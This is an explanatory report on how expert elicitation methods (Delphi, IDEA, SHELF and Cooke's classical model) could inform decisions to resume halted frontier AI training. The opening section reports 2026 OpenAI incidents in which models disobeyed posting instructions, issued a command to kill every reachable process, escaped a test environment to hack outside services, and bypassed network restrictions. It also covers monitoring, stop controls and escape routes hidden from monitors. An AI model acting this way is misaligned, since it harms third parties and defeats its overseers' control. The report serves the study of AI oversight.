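# Structured expert elicitation as a way to decide when halted AI training may resume

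## What a decision to resume AI training has to settle

Structured expert elicitation collects experts' judgments, usually as probabilities, and combines them by a written procedure that others can inspect. Nuclear regulators, volcanologists and climate scientists have used it when a decision depended on something nobody could measure in time. A resumption judgment is a decision about whether a halted activity may restart, and it often has the same problem. This report covers resumption judgments about frontier AI training, the training of the most capable models of the day. In 2026 one company had to make such a judgment several times within a few months.

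### Three halts at OpenAI

The company was OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The earliest of its three halts concerned the use of a model rather than its training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post of 20 July, describes an internal model built to work unattended for very long stretches. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not caught, so OpenAI withdrew access. Its staff then built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to keep to its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of one action at a time. To test these safeguards, they replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low in severity.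 OpenAI then restored limited access, reporting the decision with the words "we concluded" and without naming the person or committee that made it.

An outsider could check very little of this. One incident left a public trace because the model posted its results to a public code repository, despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. For the rest, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account, which doesn't give the number of replays or the share of actions caught. The company also conceded in a footnote that a replayed session may not lead to the same misbehaviour, so a clean replay may be partly due to chance. Another reader might also disagree with the "low severity" judgment. The misses OpenAI listed included a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, but it timed out before it ran.

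According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the August halt followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and of four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that it was still holding back its largest planned run. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical" in cybersecurity. "Critical" is the higher of the two danger levels in the company's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on severe risks.

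OpenAI used the two weeks to harden and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring. Staff had also suspended other workloads right after the incident, and they reviewed these one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The largest run was to wait for "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. The company did not specify how much more evidence it needed. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The August post lists only OpenAI as its author. The US government had no formal part in the related decision to delay Astra, as far as the public record shows. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration.

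An auditor would have more to check here than in July. OpenAI stated that it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something worrying, and that monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Only someone with access to the company's systems could measure either figure, and neither is a condition for restarting anything.

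The September halt is the clearest case. A model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and exchanged messages with an outside chatbot. Staff stopped that run, and the company later extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. This time it stated in advance what would end the pause. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI had to have "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weak points). Training resumed on 1 October, and the company explained the restart on 23 October.

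Press accounts disagree about when the incident happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, which is almost certainly an error, perhaps a dropped zero. OpenAI's post on X, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026) reproduces, gives 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of "11 days" from the start of the pause to the restart, and 11 days before 1 October is 20 September. That day was a Sunday, which fits Kahn's report of 26 September, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), that the escape happened the previous weekend.

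The grounds for the restart came from red-teaming, in which teams of OpenAI's own AI agents attacked the research environments and found previously unknown flaws. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, and that the company then patched them and tightened its network. In the post that ETV Bharat quotes, OpenAI said the agents had discovered no way out to the live internet that was both easy to use and easy to hide from the company's monitoring. This does not rule out routes that were difficult to use or that the monitors would have noticed, and somebody at OpenAI must have decided that those were tolerable.

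Outsiders could verify one product of the exercise, a now publicly recorded flaw in a widely used data-compression tool. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

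The fullest account of who decides came in November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. "May be" leaves it unclear when that happens, and everyone involved belongs to the organisation that wants to continue training.

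### A fixed number or an expert verdict

A company or regulator that wants a firmer basis than "we concluded" could set a numerical test beforehand and resume training when the system passes. OpenAI says it has since built a control that can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to a Chinese-language report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Meeting that limit could be a condition of restarting. Such a test is attractive because anyone with access and a stopwatch can check the result, and commercial pressure cannot change it.

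The 35-second figure may measure the wrong thing. Business Standard reported that in the September incident the run did not stop automatically as expected, people were confused about whether it should have, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A switch that works in 35 seconds does not shorten the delay before someone uses it. Similarly, in the July case, the model had gone through the company's existing evaluations, but they did not cover the behaviour that mattered. OpenAI itself concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything a model might do.

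The alternative is to ask people who know the field and let them weigh whatever they think is relevant, such as test results, near misses, an odd pattern in the logs, or the competence of the night shift. Experts can consider evidence that nobody has built a test for, but their verdict is hard to check. When a panel reports that the safeguards are adequate, a reader of the report cannot tell whether the panel spent a month on the question or hurried to finish.

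A written argument helps somewhat. OpenAI now uses safety cases, documents that argue from evidence that a system is safe in a given setting. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company has called them "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The safety case in force on 20 September shows one reason. It relied on the assumption, stated without any estimate of uncertainty, that the model could not reach the live internet, and that assumption was false. If the staff had been required to estimate the chance that it was false, they might have written 1% or 20%, and those answers call for quite different precautions.

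Appeals to scientific agreement run into the same problem on a larger scale. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Although this would ban a future technology rather than pause a training run, somebody would still have to determine whether the condition for going ahead had been met. The brief statement does not specify whether the consensus should be among machine-learning researchers, security engineers or AI company staff, whether 70% of them would be enough, or what exactly they would be agreeing to.

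The last of these matters most. If 80 of 100 researchers sign a statement calling a project safe, half of the 80 may put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and the other half at one in a hundred, which they find tolerable. Their estimates would then differ by a factor of ten thousand. The reverse can also happen, where two camps argue in public over whether a project is safe although they hold nearly the same view of the odds. Asking each researcher for a probability can reveal both situations, which a show of hands would hide.

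### What experts hand over in an elicitation

Elicitation still relies on experts but asks them for a different kind of answer. Suppose a family whose kitchen has flooded wants to know whether it will be usable in time for a party 20 days from now, and consults three builders. Asking "Will it be all right?" would get them three vague reassurances, so they ask how many days from today it will be until the kitchen has working water, power and gas. This is the target question, a question whose answer is needed for a decision but cannot be measured in time. The family will eventually know the answer, but only after they have had to decide whether to send the invitations.

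Each builder gives three quantiles. A quantile is a value that the expert thinks the truth will fall below with a stated probability. The first builder gives 8 days at 5%, 12 days at 50% and 20 days at 95%. He thinks there is a 50% chance that the work will take under 12 days and a 5% chance that it will take more than 20. The second gives 10, 20 and 40 days. The third, who has seen the wall behind the sink, gives 15, 30 and 60.

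Whether the family should believe the builder's values depends on how well calibrated his judgment is. It is well calibrated if, over many jobs, the actual time falls below each value about as often as he says it will. Of 100 kitchens, about 90 should take between his 5% and 95% values, about five should finish sooner and about five later. A single kitchen provides very little evidence of calibration. If a builder gives 20 days as his 95% value and finishes on day 25, he may have been careless, or this may be the one case in twenty that he allowed for.

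Finally, the family combine the three builders' answers into a single probability distribution, called a pooled distribution. The simplest rule is to give each builder the same weight and average their probabilities. The first builder gives a 95% probability to 20 days or less, and the second gives 50%. The third builder's probability is between 5% and 50%, and spreading it evenly between his stated values gives 20%. The average is 55%. Anyone with the nine numbers and the rule can check this average and work out how much it would change if they gave the third builder more weight because of the wall.

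For a restart, the target question might be whether any model in training will reach the live internet without authorisation within 90 days of resuming, with the listed safeguards in place. The answer is yes or no, so each expert gives one probability instead of three quantiles. The procedure does not add knowledge that the experts lack. If the network has a gap that nobody on the panel suspects, the pooled probability will be too low, yet it will look as exact as a good estimate. The procedure does give outsiders a record of who was asked what, how sure each expert was, and how the final figure was reached. OpenAI published none of this for its restarts.

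### Estimating a risk and accepting it

The builders' estimate of a 55% chance that the kitchen will be ready does not tell the family whether to send the invitations. That chance is high enough if they can fall back on pizza in the garden, but far too low if they have promised to cook a wedding dinner for eighty. The builders' knowledge of pipes and plaster gives them no special standing to judge how much the family should mind a ruined dinner.

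Deciding whether to resume training involves a factual question, how likely harm is, and a value question, how much risk is acceptable. Expert elicitation addresses only the factual question. Suppose a panel estimates a 3% chance that a model escapes within 90 days of a restart. Two officials could accept that estimate and still disagree about whether the risk is tolerable. The total risk also depends on how many restarts are planned. If four restarts in a year each carry an independent 3% chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape is about 11%.

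Companies' own rules tend to use one word to cover both how large a risk is and how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Elsewhere OpenAI has promised to slow or stop its work if continuing would pose an "unacceptable" risk. With no published restart criteria to specify how much risk these words allow, a reader who disagrees with a restart cannot tell whether to dispute the company's estimate of the risk or its tolerance for it. The same problem arises when a panel is asked directly whether it is safe to resume. An expert might answer "no" because they think an escape is probable, or because they think it is very unlikely but would still not risk it.

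Separating the questions also shows who should answer the second. OpenAI complained, with some justification, that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company bears that cost and delay, but much of the risk falls on others. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times. A panel of security experts has no mandate to weigh the cost against the risk on those organisations' behalf, and a company that profits from the restart is a poor choice to do so. Whether a regulator or a legislature should set the limit is a political question, and neither can properly be asked to set it until there is an estimate to compare it with.

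The separation is incomplete because somebody has to choose the target question, and that choice reflects a view of which harms matter. A panel asked only about unauthorised internet access would not assign a probability to the command from the July case, which would have killed every process the model could reach.

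## The Delphi method: anonymous rounds with feedback

The Delphi method lets experts share what they know without a meeting. They answer a questionnaire privately, a facilitator sends them a summary of everyone's answers, and they answer again. In the flooded kitchen example, the three builders gave their estimates separately, so the one who had seen the wall behind the sink never told the other two about it. He could have told them in a meeting, but the loudest builder, or the one with the biggest firm, might have decided the answer.

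### From choosing the panel to the final figure

The facilitator starts by choosing the panel. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend five to 20 people from different specialities, so that the members do not all share the same blind spots. Evidence on panel size is limited. Two studies comparing panels of three to 11 people found no clear difference in accuracy. For a decision to resume training, the mix of specialities probably matters more than the number of people, since a panel of only network engineers could overlook an escape that depends on a model persuading an employee.

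In the classical version, the first round has no set questions. The panellists list the issues they consider important, and the facilitator turns their lists into a questionnaire. This partly solves the problem of a panel asked only about internet access, because any member who remembered the July incident could have added destructive commands to the list. Most organisers skip this round to save effort, and none of the experiments that Rowe and Wright reviewed included it.

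The wording of a questionnaire can change the answers. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% did when the question specified letting radicals hold meetings and express their views to the community. The question "Is it safe to resume?" is vague, like the survey's general question about freedom of speech.

Each panellist then gives a first estimate in private, ideally with reasons. The facilitator circulates the answers without names, so a junior engineer can contradict the head of research without either of them knowing it. Answering privately also stops panellists from anchoring on, or staying too close to, the first number somebody says aloud. Norman Dalkey helped develop the method at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Dalkey (1969) observed in *The Delphi Method* that the person who talks most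 has a strong influence on a group's opinion, although how much someone talks has very little to do with their knowledge.

The next step is a summary, which usually gives the median and the two quartiles, the values that mark off the middle half of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires in which the facilitator invites anyone outside the middle half to defend or reconsider their answer. Working from a summary also keeps out what Dalkey called noise, the part of a discussion that serves the participants' interests and has little to do with the problem.

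The summary shows everyone the median, which may itself become an anchor. If only the outliers have to write a justification, they can also save themselves work by moving to the middle. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting reasons from the whole panel, partly because two people may give the same number for different reasons.

The panellists revise their answers privately, so nobody loses face by changing their mind. The rounds continue until the answers are fairly stable, even if they are still far apart. Two camps may have good reasons for settling on quite different estimates, and Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to hold more rounds to try to make them agree. They suggest three rounds of set questions. One study found that accuracy rose until the fourth round, and another found that it peaked at the third and then fell. Panellists also tend to drop out as the rounds go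 on.

Finally, the facilitator takes the median or mean of the last round as the group's answer. Because the answer is a statistic, no panellist has to endorse it, which reduces the pressure to conform. Every panellist counts equally, whereas Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have done well on test questions.

### The bomb estimates at RAND

Before Delphi, RAND researchers had tried combining the forecasts of horse-racing experts, which they could check within a day. Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*, traces the Delphi method to a group of logicians and mathematicians who ran experiments at RAND in the early 1950s. Their best-known experiment dealt with a question whose answer nobody could check. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) give the public account of it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

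According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel had seven members: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. In the article's paraphrase, the question was how many atomic bombs of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki type the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first anonymous answers ran from 50 to 5,000, so the highest was 100 times the lowest. After further rounds of questionnaires, the answers ran from 167 to 360, and the highest was just over twice the lowest.

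A planner could do much more with the second range than with the first. But the experts may have narrowed it by learning relevant facts from one another, or they may have moved towards the middle because everyone else was there. The figures would look the same in either case. The first range was so wide that it very probably contained the right answer, while the second could easily have missed it.

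### Whether agreement brought accuracy

To find out whether feedback improves estimates, Dalkey and his colleagues needed questions with known answers. In 1968 they ran a series of experiments, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles, asking questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses. After seeing the group's median and quartiles, they guessed again.

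Across the 220 questions Dalkey reports, the group's median moved closer to the truth on 89, moved further away on 51, and stayed the same on 80. He calculated that chance would rarely produce this improvement. But it was small compared with how much the spread of answers narrowed, and he concluded that there had been "too much convergence".

His analysis of which students changed their answers explains how this can happen. Students who kept their first answers were, on average, more accurate to begin with than those who changed theirs, so the group's mean tended to improve when the less accurate students moved towards the rest. But how far a student moved depended much more on the answer's distance from the median than on its distance from the truth. If all the panellists adopted the median, they would agree perfectly, but the median would be no more accurate than before.

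Dalkey found that, before feedback, groups whose answers were close together had smaller errors on average, although the correlation on individual questions was only 0.26. After feedback, a given spread of answers went with a larger error than the same spread had in the first round. Close agreement after three rounds is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than equally close agreement at the start, so anyone checking a restart decision would want to see the first-round answers.

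Even the first-round spread may understate the uncertainty. In two of the experiments, the students gave three quantiles for each answer instead of a single best guess. Dalkey combined these into a group distribution, which was on average three times as wide as the spread of the best guesses. It was wider because it also included each person's uncertainty about his own estimate. The builders' 50% values, for example, run from 12 to 30 days, but their full answers run from 8 to 60.

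People may also improve simply by answering twice. Rowe and Wright cite two studies in which control groups gave new estimates without seeing anyone else's and did at least as well as the groups with feedback. But in most of these experiments, the feedback was only numbers. In 1996, Rowe and Wright ran an experiment in which some participants saw the group's averages, some saw other people's reasons without the averages, and some got no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer. The other two groups made bigger changes, which did not tend to make their forecasts more accurate.

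Dalkey had earlier found that sharing reasons didn't help at all, perhaps because a student guessing at the number of telephones in Africa has few reasons worth sharing. A builder who has seen a damp wall does have one. If the other builders see only the median of 20 days, the most likely change is that he lowers his estimate towards theirs. If they read about the wall, they may raise their own estimates instead.

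### Sackman's critique and the later experiments

RAND, which invented the Delphi method, later published a long attack on it, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974). Sackman found that the method fell short of professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people. He criticised its vague questions, snap judgments on complex issues, and lack of any systematic way to decide who counted as an expert. He also cited considerable evidence that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from those of lay people. He considered the consensus that organisers reported to be "manipulated group suggestion", and recommended that governments and companies drop the conventional method until experiments established that it worked.

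Sackman examined about 150 of several hundred studies and said the evidence suggested but did not prove that most Delphi results were unreliable. He did not compare Delphi systematically with rival forecasting methods. Olaf Helmer, Dalkey's co-author, dismissed the critique as resting almost entirely on misconceptions, and in 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a whole issue to responses.

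Many of Sackman's complaints are about careless practice, which an organiser can address by avoiding vague questions and publishing the criteria for choosing the panel. His preferred alternative, a questionnaire designed by trained social scientists, would measure the experts' opinions more reliably but would not show whether those opinions were correct. His hardest complaint to answer is that Delphi's accuracy remains suspect unless its questions are linked to independently verifiable outcomes. Repeating a question three times does not answer that objection, which would also apply to a restart panel.

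Later experiments partly answered him, at least for questions with known answers. In their 1999 literature review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups did better than simple averages of separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured procedures.

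Counting wins this way does not measure how much accuracy improved. Researchers reported a significant gain over the rounds in only five of the 12 studies, and two of those five may have used the same data. The panellists were often students answering general-knowledge questions, and the feedback they received was usually simpler than in a full Delphi study. Rowe and Wright concede that a harsh reader could say the experiments tested several different techniques under one name.

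In one study, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it, which favours using real experts for a restart decision. Another study, from 1984, found that Delphi rounds improved predictions of when an event would occur but not of whether it would occur. The target question here is whether a model will reach the live internet within 90 days. A single study can't settle the matter, but it is a reason not to assume that the favourable tally applies to this question.

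### How studies define consensus

Delphi began as a forecasting method, but RAND's current guidance on such panels describes it as a way to develop group consensus, which people then use as evidence, most notably in medicine. The definition of consensus therefore matters, but there is no standard one. Some organisers require a certain share of the panel, often 70% or 80%, to choose the same answer or the same end of a scale. Others require a median above a certain mark, or a small gap between the quartiles.

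Suppose 20 panellists rate the statement "the safeguards are adequate" from 1 (disagree) to 9 (agree). Thirteen choose 7 or higher, five choose 4 to 6, and two choose 3 or lower. The panel has not reached consensus if that requires 75% of ratings to be 7 or higher, because only 65% are. It has reached consensus if the requirement is a median of at least 7, or if it is that no more than 15% of ratings are 3 or lower, since only 10% are.

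All three definitions sound reasonable, so an organiser who picks one after seeing the ratings can choose whether to report consensus without changing any answers. Similarly, if the organiser may add a round whenever agreement falls short, the feedback will tend to push the panel past the threshold. Writing down the definition and the stopping rule beforehand removes this freedom, but agreement is still not an estimate of risk.

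### Letting the experts talk

Delphi's designers distrusted meetings, so they kept the experts apart. In one of Dalkey's experiments, two groups of five took turns answering by questionnaire and by discussion. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion answers on seven, which is not statistically significant on its own. In another, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then talked in groups of two or three and answered privately a third time. The anonymous feedback improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. The discussion hardly helped on balance, improving the median on nine questions and worsening it on eight.

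In the nominal group technique, people estimate privately, talk, and then estimate privately again. Rowe and Wright report that two studies found it more accurate than Delphi, three found no notable difference, and one found it less accurate. Talking seems to do little harm if people give their final estimates alone, but the experiments do not show that it reliably helps.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) uses this sequence. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues describe the steps in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. Each expert first looks into the problem and makes a private estimate. The experts then see one another's estimates and discuss them, in person or by email, but they don't have to agree. Afterwards each makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these, usually with equal weights.

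For numerical quantities, the protocol often uses a four-step question. Suppose an expert is estimating how many minutes will pass between a serious alert and staff stopping a training run. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, say 30 minutes, then the highest, 120, then a best estimate, 60, and finally states how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that experts are less overconfident with this format than when they supply fixed quantiles.

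If the expert says 60%, the analyst has to make the answer comparable with those of experts who chose other levels. A common method is to stretch both sides of the interval in proportion, multiplying each by 80/60 to reach 80% confidence. The distance below the best estimate grows from 30 minutes to 40 and the distance above it from 60 to 80, so the new interval runs from 20 to 140 minutes. This scaling is a convention, and the expert might have given a different 80% interval if asked.

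Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers were not yet known, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would find. Fifty-eight experts in eight groups completed the second round by email, answering 13 questions. When the survey data came in, the equally weighted group estimates were often more accurate than the middle-ranking individual. Some individuals did better than their group, but the researchers could not have picked them out by their credentials. This test is more relevant than the example of telephones in Africa, because the participants were specialists predicting future events. Their final estimates were also better than their first ones, but we cannot tell from that comparison how much of the gain came from discussion, seeing the other estimates or having time to reconsider.

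The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed, relies more on discussion. It too begins with private judgments, which a facilitator shows to the group. The experts discuss their differences and then choose one probability distribution together. They try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing all their judgments and hearing the discussion, but they don't have to adopt that belief themselves. The facilitator fits a curve to the result and reads back what it implies, such as a 10% chance that the kitchen takes more than 50 days, so that the experts can correct it.

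Imagining an impartial observer allows people who still disagree to settle on a single distribution. It can also make better use of the evidence from the damp wall than equal weighting does. Equal weighting gives the third builder's estimate a third of the weight however good his evidence is, unless he persuades the others to revise theirs. An impartial observer who had heard about the wall might give his estimate most of the weight.

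An auditor can recompute an IDEA result from the experts' final answers. In SHELF, the group chooses the final distribution instead of calculating it from the private judgments, so an auditor has to rely on a record of the discussion. The group also makes this choice openly, so rank and persistence can again influence the result. If a restart panel included a company's engineers and their manager, the engineers would have to say in front of the manager how likely they thought an escape was.

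## Cooke's classical model: scoring experts and weighting their answers

Sackman objected that Delphi's accuracy would stay in doubt until somebody linked its questions to verifiable outcomes. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, built that link into his classical model, set out in a 1991 book. Besides the target questions, the experts answer calibration questions from their own field, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The analyst scores each expert on the calibration questions and uses the scores as weights when combining the answers to the target questions. In the flooded kitchen example, the family would ask each builder about ten other kitchens before deciding how much his estimate should count. The model is called "classical" because its main score comes from classical statistical testing.

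### Four conditions and a commitment in advance

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) separates three aims a panel can have. A census reports the spread of opinion across a whole field, so an expert with an outlying view on a panel of five might get a weight of 1/100 if hardly anyone outside the panel shares it. A political consensus gives each interest group the same number of seats and the same weight. Cooke's aim is a rational consensus, in which the group agrees on a method before anyone knows what answer it will produce.

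The method has to meet four conditions, which Cooke takes from general scientific practice. Scrutability means reviewers can see all the data and tools, including the experts' names and answers, and can reproduce the result. Empirical control means the experts' numbers are checked against measurements. Neutrality means the method of scoring and combining answers encourages experts to state their true opinions and does not bias the result. Fairness means nobody ranks the experts before processing their answers.

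Scrutability is limited in practice because the published studies list the experts and their qualifications but do not say who gave which answer. An outside reader can recompute the result but cannot tell who gave an extreme estimate. Reputation is a poor guide to who will score well, which supports the fairness principle even though it may seem too generous to junior panellists. In his lecture *Expert Elicitation* (2013), Aspinall, who has run many of these studies, reports large discrepancies between how a group of reservoir engineers ranked one another and how they ranked on the calibration questions.

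Members of the group do not have to believe the result, but a member who wants to withdraw after seeing it must show that the method violated a necessary condition that nobody had mentioned. Members can still leave because the result hurts their interests, but Cooke does not count that as rational dissent. If a company and a regulator had both committed to a method for a restart decision, neither could later switch to another way of averaging because it gave a more convenient risk estimate.

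This is a heavy burden for a dissenter. A regulator might notice afterwards that all the calibration questions were about hardware faults, although the target question was about an AI model's behaviour. That is a good objection, but it may not count as a new condition. Cooke and Goossens also concede that their model meets the four conditions but does not follow from them, so someone could accept all four and prefer a different formula. Hanea and Nane (2021) write in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that part of the field rejects the model but that, to their knowledge, nobody has proposed a further condition that it violates.

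### Choosing the calibration questions

Empirical control requires suitable questions, and Cooke and Goossens argue that these must exist for any problem suited to experts. Expert judgment is for quantities that people can't measure directly but that are related to ones they have measured. For example, toxicologists do not test lethal doses on people, but they have measurements for other species. This excludes the speed of light, which physicists have already measured, and the inclinations of a god, on which nobody could assemble a panel. If an analyst can't find relevant questions, Cooke and Goossens advise giving up on rational consensus and settling for one of the other two aims.

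Calibration questions differ in when the true value becomes known and how close they are to the target question. Hanea and Nane rank the four types as follows.

| | Same field as the target question | Adjacent field |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction (nobody knows the answer yet) | Most desirable | Reasonable |
| Retrodiction (the answer exists, but the experts do not know it) | Reasonable | Last resort |

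In a hypothetical example of the most desirable type of calibration question, a panel meets in November 2019 to estimate the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030. The analyst also asks about the share in 2015–2018, which the World Health Organization will not publish until December, so the experts cannot remember or look up the answer. A confidential report on past Salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces would supply retrodictions. These are in the same field as the target question if it is about infections in those provinces, but only in an adjacent field if it is about the whole European Union.

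A question about the right subject can also fail. In an early study of space debris, the analysts asked how many tracked particles entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts assumed steady growth, but the true numbers varied almost randomly from year to year. Cooke and Goossens consider this an unsuccessful choice because the experts had no relevant year-by-year knowledge to apply. Hanea and Nane add that questions should make experts reason about uncertainty instead of testing their memory, and should have the same format as the target questions.

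That last requirement is a problem for restart decisions. Whether a model will reach the live internet within 90 days is a yes-or-no question, whereas in nearly all applications of the classical model, experts give quantiles of a continuous quantity. Cooke proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but people have rarely used it, and it needs many more calibration questions. Counting escapes instead would not help much. If an expert's 50% value is one escape, the only lower whole number for the 5% value is zero, which strictly implies a 5% chance of fewer than zero escapes. A quantity such as the number of minutes between a serious alert and staff stopping the run would suit the method much better.

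A typical study begins with a trial run on one expert to find ambiguous wording. The whole panel then meets to discuss the issues, practise on about five questions and see how the scoring works. Afterwards, an analyst interviews each expert alone. Most of the studies that Cooke and Goossens review took one to three person-months, partly because finding calibration questions takes work. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, so a company using this method would have to do most of the preparation before a halt.

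### The calibration score

An expert who gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divides the possible answers into four ranges: up to the 5% value, between the 5% and 50% values, between the 50% and 95% values, and above the 95% value. The expert has in effect said that the true value will fall in these ranges with probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

After N calibration questions, the analyst counts the true values in each range and divides by N. This gives the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The mismatch between the observed shares and the stated probabilities is

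I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄),

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty range adds nothing. The sum is zero if the shares equal the probabilities, and it grows as they move apart.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will rarely match p exactly, so the analyst works out how often luck alone would produce a mismatch at least this large. If the true values fall into the ranges independently, with the stated probabilities, then 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for comparing counts with expectations. The calibration score is the chance that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as the value observed:

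calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p)).

Suppose experts A and B each answer ten questions. For A, one true value falls in the lowest range, four in each of the two middle ranges and one in the highest. The two outer ranges each contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069 to the mismatch, and the two middle ranges each contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The total is 0.044, and multiplying it by 20 gives 0.89. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least that large about 83% of the time. B is overconfident, with ranges so narrow that six of the ten true values fall outside them. The table shows both experts and three other possible results.

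| True values in the four ranges | 2N × I(s, p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (expert A) | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 (A with one value moved) | 3.56 | 0.31 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 (expert B) | 15.01 | 0.002 |

Nobody can score higher than A on ten questions, because a calibrated expert would have half a true value in each outer range, which is impossible. An expert whose 5% to 95% ranges contain all ten true values scores only 0.55, because the ranges look slightly too wide.

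### Why the score does not measure closeness to the truth

The calibration score is a p-value. A's score of 0.83 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by luck, do at least this badly about 83% of the time. It does not mean that A is 83% accurate or has an 83% chance of being well calibrated. The ten answers therefore provide no evidence against A's calibration, which is weaker than evidence that A is well calibrated. Two of the ten true values fell outside A's 5% to 95% ranges, twice as many as expected on average. If the same proportions held over 100 questions, the score would be 0.03. Analysts therefore have to recalculate scores with the smaller N before comparing studies with different numbers of questions.

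The calculation uses only the range each true value falls in, not its distance from the expert's values. If an expert's 50% and 95% values are 60 and 200 minutes, true values of 61 and 199 count the same. Hanea and Nane give an example in which two experts answer ten questions with identical 5% and 95% values. Their 50% values differ on four questions, where the first expert's are exactly right. An exact hit counts as falling in the range below, so the true values split 1, 6, 2, 1 across the first expert's ranges, and that expert scores 0.39. The second expert, who was further from the truth on all four, has the same split as A and scores 0.83.

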